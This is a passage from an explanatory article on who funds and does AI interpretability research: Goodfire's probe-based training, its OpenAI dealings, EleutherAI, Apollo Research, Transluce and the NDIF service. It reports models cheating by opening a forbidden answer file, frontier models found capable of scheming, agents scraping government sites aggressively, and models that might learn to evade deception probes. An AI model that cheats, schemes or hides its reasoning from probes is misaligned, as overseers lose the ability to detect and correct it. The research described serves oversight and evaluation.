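where d is the feature's direction, z is how strongly the feature is active, and g is the push that training gives to the model's activations at that point in the text. Take an imaginary model of three neurons and a text with only one point, at which g is (0.6, 0.5, 0). If the maths feature has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 2, it scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the pirate feature has direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 3, it scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This text would therefore teach the pirate voice slightly more strongly than the maths. A user could type a request to stop talking like a pirate, and software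 would find the features whose labels match and leave those changes out of training.

Deleting the pirate part of each update does not work, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change. Goodfire looks for methods that avoid this problem. McGrath cites one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, as an inspiration. It switches a concept off while the model trains, so the model has to learn the task without it.

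Goodfire has also used probes to reward a model during reinforcement learning. In one project it trained a language model to make fewer false statements, or hallucinations, and reported that it had cut them by half. The probe read the activations of a separate copy of the model whose weights were kept fixed. The model in training could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations.

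Critics share Amodei's worry that training a model on interpretability findings could make them unreliable for checking the finished model. Suppose a probe for deception reads only the first of three neurons and flags any activation above 0.5. If that neuron's activation is 0.9 when the model deceives, the probe flags it. Training that penalises high activations on that neuron might make the model honest, but it might instead move the same information to the second neuron. The probe would then read 0, and the model would still deceive. Some people in AI safety call such training "the most forbidden technique". They worry most about a frontier lab using it on a very capable model, because an inspector might then find nothing wrong.

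A frozen copy prevents this kind of evasion, but a model might still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy classifies as true. In an online discussion that month, one critic guessed that reinforcement learning could be worse than training directly through a probe, because a model might learn to evade many probes instead of one.

McGrath answered with results and a proposal. In the hallucination project, the probe could still detect hallucinations after the model had been trained on billions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This is useful evidence against the claim that such training always makes a probe stop working. But it comes from Goodfire's own tests on one kind of behaviour, and hallucinations may be easier to deal with than deliberate deception.

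McGrath proposed using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. Tools for training have to use little compute because a developer runs them constantly, and SAEs might work. A developer inspects a finished model far less often, so it can use slower tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. McGrath admitted that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models store information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too. All such solutions were hypothetical, McGrath wrote, and would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run. McGrath also promised that Goodfire was not trying to build superintelligence through AI that improves itself.

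Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on similar methods, defended the research without endorsing its use on frontier models. Nanda pointed out that all training rewards a proxy for what developers want, and saw no principled reason to allow proxies based on a model's behaviour but forbid those based on its activations. Internal signals might also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. In February 2026 it was still not settled whether interpretability worked as a test, and Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector for models.

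Nanda did think some versions were riskier than others. If a developer trains against one fixed probe, the model may learn to avoid it, but a researcher can probably train a new probe afterwards and find the information again. If the developer replaces the probe every hundred steps, training penalizes every arrangement of the activations that a simple probe could read, and researchers may end up with a model none of their probes can read. Nanda was also less worried about training a model to write tidier code than about training it to stop showing signs of deception.

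Participants disagreed most sharply about how soon labs might adopt the technique. Nanda expected it to be very awkward to add to a frontier lab's training systems, and would have been very surprised to see it there soon. One critic asked why a developer couldn't just add a probe's score to reinforcement learning. Nanda agreed that this version would be only fairly annoying, but still thought labs would do it only for a significant gain. Another participant replied that the changes would take a few days at most. Another critic argued that labs tend to adopt a profitable method unless someone has proved that it hides bad behaviour, and that they should instead require proof that it does not. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test for this even if Goodfire never did, and suggested giving the task to a trainee on the MATS programme.

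Nanda is probably right that the experiments are worth doing and that outsiders can do many of them. The critics have a good point about who should judge the results, because Goodfire hopes to sell the technique, which it has continued to develop. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reported on a paper that Goodfire released on 5 November 2026. In one experiment, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, the models learned to look almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise this, and says the technique sharply reduces the impulse to cheat. It had tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the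 probes more accurate. But larger models might also find more ways round the probes.

### The forum debate about Goodfire's customers

The same online discussion produced predictions about Goodfire's business. A critic asked whether leading AI companies would be among its primary customers, since they would gain most from better training. McGrath thought this highly unlikely and called them terrible customers, for three commercial reasons:

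- Each would want exclusive use of the technology, so Goodfire could sell to only one of them, and the contract would have to be enormous.
- A lab that faced an enormous bill would have a strong incentive to develop the technology itself, since the work is close to what it already does.
- Goodfire could hardly fit its methods into a lab's training system without revealing how they worked.

McGrath still would not rule out selling to the labs. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, or a training method that had proved safe. Such a method would help only if developers used it on the models that mattered.

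The critic welcomed the answer but expected a lab to buy Goodfire, perhaps after a partnership or after buying some of its products. McGrath's reasons for expecting few contracts with labs were also reasons to expect an offer for the company, because a purchase would remove most of the obstacles he had listed. A lab that owned Goodfire would have exclusive use of its methods and no reason to cut it out.

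The critic also doubted that investors would value Goodfire at $1.25 billion unless they expected it to help train frontier models. But Nanda had the impression that training with interpretability was one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. Nanda suggested that Goodfire might earn money from scientific discoveries or from companies that train their own models, and that some investors were willing to make speculative bets on companies without a clear business plan.

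The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some of these agreements were secret. The critic argued that this made Goodfire a poor choice to investigate whether its own technique was dangerous. McGrath declined to discuss the details but said that Goodfire no longer included such agreements in its default paperwork. McGrath accepted that people might trust the company less for now and hoped that its conduct would change their minds, but did not say whether Goodfire had released people who had already signed. This matters because outsiders learn about a private company's problems mostly from current and former staff.

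### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI approached Goodfire in the summer of 2026, within months of that exchange, for help explaining its security breaches. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the talks. According to IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial deal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher who argues that most neurons have one main function. Cammarata developed this unusual view outside the frontier labs, and it made Goodfire more attractive to OpenAI.

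The talks ended without a purchase. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed that the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. If the February valuation included the new investment, the investors who had put in $150 million owned about 12% of Goodfire. At a price of $5 billion, that stake would have been worth about $600 million, a fourfold return in less than a year. The company's backers evidently did not insist on the first profitable sale. But the reported motive for staying independent was commercial, so a higher offer or a bad year for sales might lead the company to sell. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, invited readers to draw their own conclusions about the managers' motives.

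Goodfire has agreed to work with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as participants. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work temporarily inside a lab, with access to its internal models and records. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Mother Jones judged Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. TheZvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

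Contract work would still leave the field less exposed to cuts at the labs than a purchase would. As an invented example, suppose Goodfire does 10% of all interpretability work and none of it depends on a lab. If a lab bought Goodfire and frontier labs later cut their interpretability work by 40%, the purchase would add 4 percentage points (0.4 × 10%) to the field's loss. If Goodfire stayed independent but assigned a quarter of its work to OpenAI, the contract would add only 1 point. The added risk therefore depends on how large the OpenAI project becomes.

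By early December, the forecasts from February had done as follows.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| McGrath: frontier labs are highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's primary customers | Goodfire works with OpenAI, but the companies have not said what OpenAI pays, if anything |
| McGrath: Goodfire might sell monitoring tools to labs | Goodfire agreed to monitor training runs at OpenAI |
| The critic: a lab will probably buy Goodfire, perhaps after a partnership | OpenAI explored a purchase, did not complete one, and became a partner |
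| Nanda: labs will not use model internals to train frontier models in the near future | No frontier lab appears to have announced that it does |

The critic predicted that a lab would want to buy Goodfire, but not that the company would refuse. The forecast has not failed, though, because the critic expected a partnership to come before the purchase. McGrath's view of the labs as customers has held up less well. Goodfire's managers reportedly turned OpenAI down partly because they hoped to sell to several AI developers, and it is hard to see how selling to those developers would be worth more than $5 billion if none of them were a frontier lab.

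Nanda's forecast depends on a distinction between monitoring a training run with probes and training the model on the probes' scores, and that distinction may not last. Goodfire can keep its probes' scores out of the training. But if OpenAI's researchers adjust the training each time a probe flags something, and keep the adjustments that make the flags disappear, they are selecting for models that the probe does not flag. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, where a model might receive millions of scores, but it still comes from the kind of repeated checking that Amodei advised developers to limit.

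### What a public benefit corporation can refuse

Simplify, a job site, describes Goodfire as a public-benefit lab. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. In Delaware, where most American startups with venture funding are incorporated, a PBC's directors must balance that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. If a frontier lab offered to buy the company, directors could consider whether the lab would end the research or keep the results secret, and could turn down the highest bid with less risk of losing a shareholder lawsuit.

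The status gives directors a reason to refuse a sale but does not forbid one. A lab can buy a PBC if the board agrees and the holders of a majority of the shares vote in favour. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not customers, researchers or the public, can sue to stop the sale for betraying the company's purpose, and in a private company they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. Investors' contracts, which are private in Goodfire's case, may matter more than the charter because they often let a majority force the remaining shareholders to join a sale.

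PBC status also doesn't stop a lab from hiring the company's researchers one at a time. It doesn't guarantee that a company will put long-term research first either, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also PBCs. Goodfire reportedly stayed independent because of the company's future value, a reason the directors of an ordinary corporation could have given too.

Publishing the research protects the field regardless of who owns the company. McGrath wrote in February that Goodfire expected to release substantial amounts of its work on interpretability tools. A later owner could stop further releases, but it could not take back papers that researchers had already read or code already released under an open licence.

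## The case for nonprofits: EleutherAI, Apollo Research and Transluce

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a lab cannot buy it the way OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. It also doesn't need a product, so its researchers can give away models and tools, publish results that a company might keep for its customers, and work on questions that no customer would pay to answer. Apollo Research, then a nonprofit in London, complained in its *18-month update* (2024) that most interpretability research closely followed the directions frontier labs were pursuing. It thought an organisation outside the labs should improve interpretability methods and look for flaws in them, and it offered to become that organisation if a large funder would support it.

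Thirteen months later, Apollo became a company. Its history is a warning about the nonprofit route, while EleutherAI's is more encouraging. Transluce, the youngest of the three, is still a nonprofit but now publishes mostly research other than interpretability.

### EleutherAI and the Pythia models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not released. The volunteers published a large collection of training text, the Pile, at the end of that year, and the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models in 2021. In early 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI says was for a time the world's largest open-source language model. The group incorporated as a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. By then the public could get large models elsewhere, so EleutherAI shifted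 from producing them to studying how they learn.

The Pythia models, which EleutherAI released in 2023, were designed for that purpose. Companies that publish a model's weights usually publish only the finished version. EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved 154 copies of each, called checkpoints, at different points in training. It also published the training text and the order in which it was used. A researcher can load a model as it was a tenth of the way through training and find out exactly which text it had been trained on by then, which outsiders could rarely do before Pythia.

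Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used the checkpoints for *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research on another model had shown how that model produces this answer. Some of its attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, detect that "John" appears twice. Others suppress the repeated name, and still others copy the remaining name into the answer. Researchers call a set of parts that work together like this a circuit.

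Tigges and colleagues followed circuits like this one through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and other heads took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Models of different sizes also acquired each ability after training on similar amounts of text. Researchers could not have learned this from finished models alone. The results suggest that findings from small models, which groups with little computing power can study, may hold for larger ones. But the tasks were simple and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. EleutherAI's Biderman was a co-author, so the study was not entirely the work of outsiders.

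EleutherAI relied on computing time donated by Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, to make these models. Stability AI is not a frontier lab in the sense used here, and it could not have taken the models back after EleutherAI published them. A similar donation might be harder to find for a much larger model.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, granted EleutherAI $2.64 million over four years for interpretability. That is $660,000 a year, within the salary range Anthropic advertised for one research post in June 2026. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists an interpretability team of three under Nora Belrose. If the grant had to support all three, it would provide $220,000 a year for each, which would also have to cover computing. The team also works on safeguards for open-weight models and ways of tracing a model's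 behaviour to its training data.

EleutherAI says its current interpretability programme, "Interpretability Over Time", studies how a model's behaviour and internal structure emerge during training, and what shaped them. Pythia had essentially the same purpose. The team has therefore kept to one subject while Google DeepMind and Anthropic both changed direction, and the length of its grant probably helped. If the four-year grant began in 2023, the money runs out in 2027, and EleutherAI will then need a new grant or another source of income.

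The labs influenced EleutherAI mainly through what they and other companies chose to release. Its volunteers came together because OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, and they stopped concentrating on large models when such models became easier to get. This dependence was fairly harmless, because EleutherAI was filling gaps the companies had left.

### Interpretability at Apollo Research

Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It called itself an evaluations organisation from the beginning, but it divided its research between interpretability and tests of behaviour. Its aim was to detect deception. The founders thought that interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most capable models, and that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool every test of behaviour. They hoped to combine the two approaches before that happened. Open Philanthropy recommended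 a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 for research "with a focus on interpretability" and on whether models are deceptive, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*.

Apollo Research (2024) reported mostly negative results from its interpretability team's main project in its first year, the Local Interaction Basis, a way of rewriting activations so that fewer features in one layer of a model affect those in the next. The team had tried to develop a new theory and a matching method in about nine months, and had moved to large models before the method clearly worked on small ones. A nonprofit that is free to publish may also have its own reasons not to. Apollo kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared that publication would help developers make AI more capable, and later said that the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected.

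Apollo's behavioural tests produced results sooner than its interpretability research. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo demonstrated that a language model under pressure could deceive its user. The British government's AI Safety Institute hired Apollo to develop tests for deception, and in 2024 OpenAI had Apollo test its o1 model before release. Apollo found that several frontier models were capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers or users do not share. By the end of that year, its income came from commercial contracts with governments and frontier labs as well as donations. The labs' demand for testing gave Apollo a financial reason to do less interpretability, without the labs having to ask for that.

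Apollo still had ambitious plans for interpretability in December 2024. It was developing parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, and testing probes for deception. Early results suggested that the probes could serve as an extra safeguard but were not reliable enough to use alone. Apollo's interpretability lead, Lee Sharkey, was also writing a review of the field's open problems with colleagues. A large philanthropic donor had commissioned a proposal for a programme to support mechanistic interpretability. That commission led to the review, through which a small nonprofit helped set the field's agenda.

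In both of its 2024 updates, Apollo said that its leaders spent too much time raising funds, which left them less time for research and management. It could not match industry salaries or make job offers quickly, and it lost some candidates and employees to industry. In December 2024 it had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would each commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis.

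Sharkey was one of the four leaders who signed that update. By June 2025, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, he had left Apollo for Goodfire, though it isn't clear why. Goodfire had just raised $50 million, and McGrath had been one of Apollo's official advisers, so Sharkey was joining a better-funded group that already knew Apollo's work.

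Much of the research went with Lee Sharkey to Goodfire, where his team is working on several versions of parameter decomposition, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. Bushnaq, who is also a mentor on the MATS training programme, was part of Apollo's founding team and helped start this line of research. Stefan Heimersheim, who also helped develop the method, went from Apollo to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He left FAR.AI in February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*.

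The field lost little when these researchers left Apollo, because Goodfire, which is also outside the frontier labs, took up the work Apollo had stopped doing. But investors now fund a project that began on donations, and its future depends on Goodfire's business.

### Apollo's conversion to a company

Apollo announced on 20 January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It is no longer a nonprofit, and interpretability is no longer one of its main activities. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three areas of work:

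- research on whether and how scheming will arise in future models
- monitoring of coding agents, including a product called Watcher that can block an agent's actions as they happen
- policy advice to governments

The update does not mention an interpretability team.

Apollo Research (2026) said its main reasons were demand and scale. It expected the market for its evaluations and safety research to keep growing, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to serve it. It also wanted to build safety products. The investment firm 50Y led its seed round (a startup's first substantial investment). Apollo did not announce the amount, but said investors had offered more than it needed. Philanthropists will continue to pay for some of its research and its policy work.

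Apollo had been open from the start about the possibility of this change. In 2023 it said that it would ideally rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, and that two things would affect whether it tried a for-profit form: how much philanthropic money was available, and whether it could find a product that both earned money and made AI safer. By 2026 it had spent more than two years looking for secure donations and believed that monitoring was such a product. Donors who had supported Apollo for its interpretability research may still have been disappointed.

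Apollo also had to deal with property that donors had paid for. A charity's assets are supposed to serve its charitable purpose, so its managers cannot just give them to a company in which they may own shares. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price, which Apollo has not announced. The nonprofit's remaining money will go to its original mission. Apollo's examples of that mission do not include interpretability; they are evaluations, the science of scheming and policy on loss of control.

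To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so mission directors held a third of them, and they will still hold a third if it grows to six. They can argue against a decision but could not outvote the other directors. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been an official adviser to Apollo since 2024. He knows the organisation well, but a complete outsider might have been more independent. The arrangement still gives more protection than public benefit status alone, which does not require any director to be independent of investors.

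### Whether scale required the change

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a longer defence alongside the announcement, in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He compared AI safety to solar power, which at first depended on scientific discoveries and suited universities, but later needed large-scale manufacturing and suited companies. He thought researchers in some parts of AI safety could now learn at least as much from customers as from traditional research.

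Hobbhahn's argument about scale is that AI systems can increasingly run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other systems and monitor them, so an organisation can do more by buying more computing power. He expected that it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He wanted philanthropists to fund more of this, but guessed that venture investors usually move faster.

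Some nonprofits have raised money on this scale. FAR.AI announced over $30 million from several funders for its safety research (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). That would pay for three years of computing at the bottom of Hobbhahn's range, but less than four months at the top. Apollo's two known grants from Open Philanthropy came to about $3.7 million. It is therefore plausible that Apollo needed investors for the work it now wanted to do, but much less clear that interpretability research required them. EleutherAI's team has kept going on far less, although parameter decomposition may become expensive if researchers apply it to large models.

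Hobbhahn says the whole case depends on whether work for customers also makes future, more capable systems safer. If it does not, he writes, products are an actively bad idea. He expects monitoring to pass this test but admits nobody has yet confirmed it in practice. He also warns that a company can get "pulled sideways", for example if it builds safety monitors and then finds that customers will pay more to use them to analyse what their AI can do. This warning applies to Apollo, whose own product is a monitor. He also worries about motivated reasoning, because someone can nearly always argue that a profitable detour will help safety in the long run.

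In the discussion of *The case for AGI safety products*, readers also objected that better monitors could speed up AI development by making AI more reliable for businesses and therefore more profitable. Hobbhahn accepted that monitors might make some applications more useful, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of lab employees already work on full-time.

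Sharkey had left at least six months before the conversion, so the conversion itself did not end Apollo's leading role in interpretability. Hobbhahn also thought interpretability could suit a company, listing it among the fields that could support safety products and giving Goodfire as an example. The order of events suggests a different explanation. Apollo's tests of behaviour gave clear results while its first interpretability method did not, labs and governments wanted more tests, and no donor offered enough long-term money to support an interpretability group of the size Apollo wanted. The research results and the lack of a funder probably mattered more than the prospect of profit, which became important later. Apollo has not published enough about its decisions for outsiders to be sure.

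### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024. In their founding letter, they argued that companies with a commercial interest in AI should not be the main judges of its safety, and that tools for inspecting models should be open so that others can check them. They planned to try their tools publicly on open-weight models before working with labs and governments to bring internal tests up to the same standard.

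One of their first tools, Monitor, shows which neurons are active while a model answers a question, describes them in English and lets the user suppress them. A commenter on the letter described using it to investigate why a Llama model had said there were zero r's in "berry". Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The commenter suppressed them, and the model gave the right answer, two. This is only one case, and suppressing some unrelated neurons might also have changed the answer. But it shows how someone with no connection to a lab can form a guess about a model's mistake and test it.

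Transluce has also developed its own interpretability methods. In late 2025 it reported that researchers can trace a model's computations through relatively few ordinary neurons. Nanda, commenting on Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, said this meant researchers could do without more elaborate tools such as transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. In August 2026 Transluce extended activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, to models with a trillion parameters, which shows that outside groups are not limited to studying tiny models.

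However, most of its recent publications are about behaviour. The table shows the number of entries in Transluce's *Research* up to early November 2026. The last column covers only those whose titles or descriptions clearly concern a model's internals.

| Year | All entries | Entries about model internals |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| 2026 | 16 | 1 |

The count exaggerates the change. The list includes announcements and essays, three of the 2026 entries are short posts by volunteers, and some of the others may involve interpretability that isn't mentioned in their titles. The count also doesn't measure how much time or money each project took. Still, much of Transluce's work is now on evaluations and on incidents in which AI agents misbehave on the public internet. In September 2026 it reported finding agents that appeared to have used aggressive methods to get public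 data from American and Canadian government websites.

A mental health study from August 2026 is typical of the evaluations. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour in dozens of models. Newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide openly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce published unfavourable findings, even though a group in its position might worry that harsh criticism would end the labs' cooperation. It planned to release its tools by the end of the year.

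Its best-known tool, Docent, also deals mostly with behaviour. Docent uses AI to search long records of what agents did. By about the end of 2025, more than 25 organisations had used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo. Anthropic used it in safety tests of Claude 4 before release. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for independent tests, and it is taking part in OpenAI's embedded assessments.

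Transluce probably moved towards evaluations in response to demand, as Apollo had done two years earlier, but without giving up its nonprofit status or its research on model internals. In 2026 there were more serious incidents to investigate, and governments and labs were taking outside evaluators more seriously. No single lab or funder seems to have caused the move. Transluce's founders always meant to study both behaviour and internal computation, and they released tools for each on the first day.

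Transluce is unusually open about its finances. Around the end of 2025, it was trying to raise $11 million for a year's work, and about 20% of its funding was earned revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing directly from the companies that develop frontier models. As of November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations.

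The policy forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control or rule out a research subject. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in an AI developer from evaluating that company's systems, and requires Transluce to disclose relevant donations when it publishes results. These rules deal fairly well with direct pressure. Anthropic's managers could close an interpretability team without affecting what their employees give to charity. But those employees probably hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so a fall in the value of AI companies could quickly reduce their donations. If donations from staff of the two labs fell by half, Transluce would lose 19% of its revenue when other donors might also be cutting back.

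### Smaller nonprofits

Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up the features that SAEs have found in a model, see which texts activate them and try changing them. This saves researchers from building the software themselves. Much of what people study there comes from the labs, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, so the site would have less new material if a lab stopped releasing SAEs, even if that lab had never funded it.

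Timaeus works on a more theoretical question that would be hard to turn into a product. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how a model's training data and design affect what it learns. A central idea is to measure how much a model's weights can change before its errors increase noticeably. Suppose that a model has a single weight, w, whose best value is 0, and that the extra error from any other value is w². If researchers allow an extra error of 0.0001, w can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of 0.02. If the extra error is w⁴ instead, w can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general the size of the acceptable region shrinks roughly in proportion to

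ε^λ,

where ε is the extra error allowed and λ is called the learning coefficient. In the example λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower λ means that more settings of the weights work almost equally well, which the theory treats as a sign of a simpler solution. Researchers can estimate λ at successive checkpoints and look for changes that might mark the moment when a model learns something new.

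This work needs patient funders and checkpoints like those EleutherAI published. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000, slightly more than the grant Apollo started with. Hobbhahn thinks companies can do a lot of safety research, but that almost all theoretical work should be done outside them, because investors would push it towards something with a clearer business case.

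## The case for universities and shared public infrastructure

Universities are the traditional home for theoretical work like Timaeus's. A tenured professor can spend ten years on a method that the labs have dropped, and a doctoral student in the United States usually has about five. At Anthropic, by contrast, Lindsey's team now concentrates on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, though it also does some basic research. Public agencies usually plan grants for several years and choose projects on the advice of other scientists, so a group doesn't lose its funding when a company releases a better chatbot.

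Tenure secures a professor's own salary, but not the students, engineers and computing that experiments require, and most professors have to win new grants for those every few years. Even a group with plenty of time may be unable to run a large model. Supporters of public research therefore want grants and also shared facilities, like the telescopes that astronomers share. The main example in interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service led by Northeastern University in Boston. Researchers can use it to examine large open-weight models without owning computers that could run them.

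### Why large models were out of reach

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and looked up the largest model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. Open-weight models that scored above 70% already existed, so secrecy at the frontier labs could not fully explain why researchers studied weaker ones.

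The largest open models are hard to study partly because they need so much memory. Each parameter usually takes up two bytes, so the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs 810 gigabytes for its weights alone. A group with 80-gigabyte graphics processors would need at least eleven of them, spread over more than one machine, and would have to adapt its experiment to a model split across them. David Bau, the Northeastern professor who leads NDIF, wrote in a July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, that models with more than about 100 billion parameters were out of reach for most academics in practice, even though anyone could download them.

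Some of the researchers in the survey may have preferred small models. A student who wants to follow every step of a computation has good reason to start with a small model, and work on EleutherAI's Pythia models suggests that some findings carry over to larger ones. But some abilities appear only in large models, so researchers can't study them in small ones.

### How an experiment runs on NDIF

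NDIF works with nnsight, a free software package in which researchers write their experiments. Researchers can use a method called activation patching to find where a model stores the location of a famous building. They run two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copy an activation from the first into the second. If the model then answers "Paris" for the Colosseum, the copied activation probably carried the location.

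On NDIF, the experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher opens the model in nnsight, which downloads a description of the model's structure but not its weights.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of Python: save the activations of layer 40 at the end of "Eiffel Tower", then run the other prompt and put the saved values in place of layer 40's activations at the end of "Colosseum".
3. Instead of running these lines, nnsight converts them into an intervention graph, which lists the values to read, the calculations to do with them and the places to put the results. It sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
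4. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory. If the model is very large, NDIF has divided its weights among several processors, and each receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part.
5. The model processes the prompts, and NDIF carries out the researcher's instructions when the computation reaches layer 40.
6. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save, such as the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome".

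To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has three neurons in layer 40, and later layers score "Paris" at four times the first neuron's activation and "Rome" at four times the second's.

| Prompt | Activations | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Colosseum | (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.4 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Colosseum, with the first neuron copied | (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
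| Colosseum, with all three copied | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Copying the first neuron alone is enough to change the answer to "Paris", though only just. Researchers often report how much of the difference between the two prompts a copy accounts for:

share = (gap after copying − gap before) / (gap in the Eiffel Tower prompt − gap before)

For the first neuron this is (0.4 + 2.8) / (3.2 + 2.8), or 53%. Copying the third neuron would change nothing, because it has the same value in both prompts. The method finds only the parts of a model whose values differ between the prompts, so the results depend heavily on which prompts the researcher chooses. In a real model the researcher would repeat the test at every layer and word, or 800 times for 80 layers and ten words.

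An intervention graph cannot contain cycles. For example, a researcher cannot use an activation from layer 50 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 50 depends on layer 10. Otherwise, nnsight allows nearly anything a researcher could do locally with PyTorch, the standard programming library for this work. In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used three lines of nnsight code to set three neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10 while it completed the phrase "The truth is the". The change reversed the meaning of the model's answer, producing words like "lie" instead of "truth".

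Several researchers can use one copy of a model at once, because each graph affects only its own request and nobody can alter the stored weights. This improves on Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, which ran whatever code a researcher wrote. That made sharing unsafe, so every user needed a separate copy of the model.

### What a shared copy saves

Loading a model can take much longer than the experiment itself. On a university machine with four H100 processors, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed about six seconds to load the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a third of a second to patch activations for 32 prompts. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. The NDIF service had already loaded the model, so loading time there was negligible, but sending a request over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more, so a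 student with a smaller model would do better to run it locally.

The graph also keeps most of the data on NDIF's computers. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models among volunteers, has to send activations to the researcher's computer and wait for the changed versions to come back. The two systems ran models about equally fast under normal use, but NDIF was much faster when researchers changed activations. The biggest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers with 16,384 values each, so at two bytes per value it produces about 4 megabytes of activations for each word or part of a word. The activations for a thousand of these would take over a minute to download at 60 megabytes a second, while the scores for two cities would arrive almost at once.

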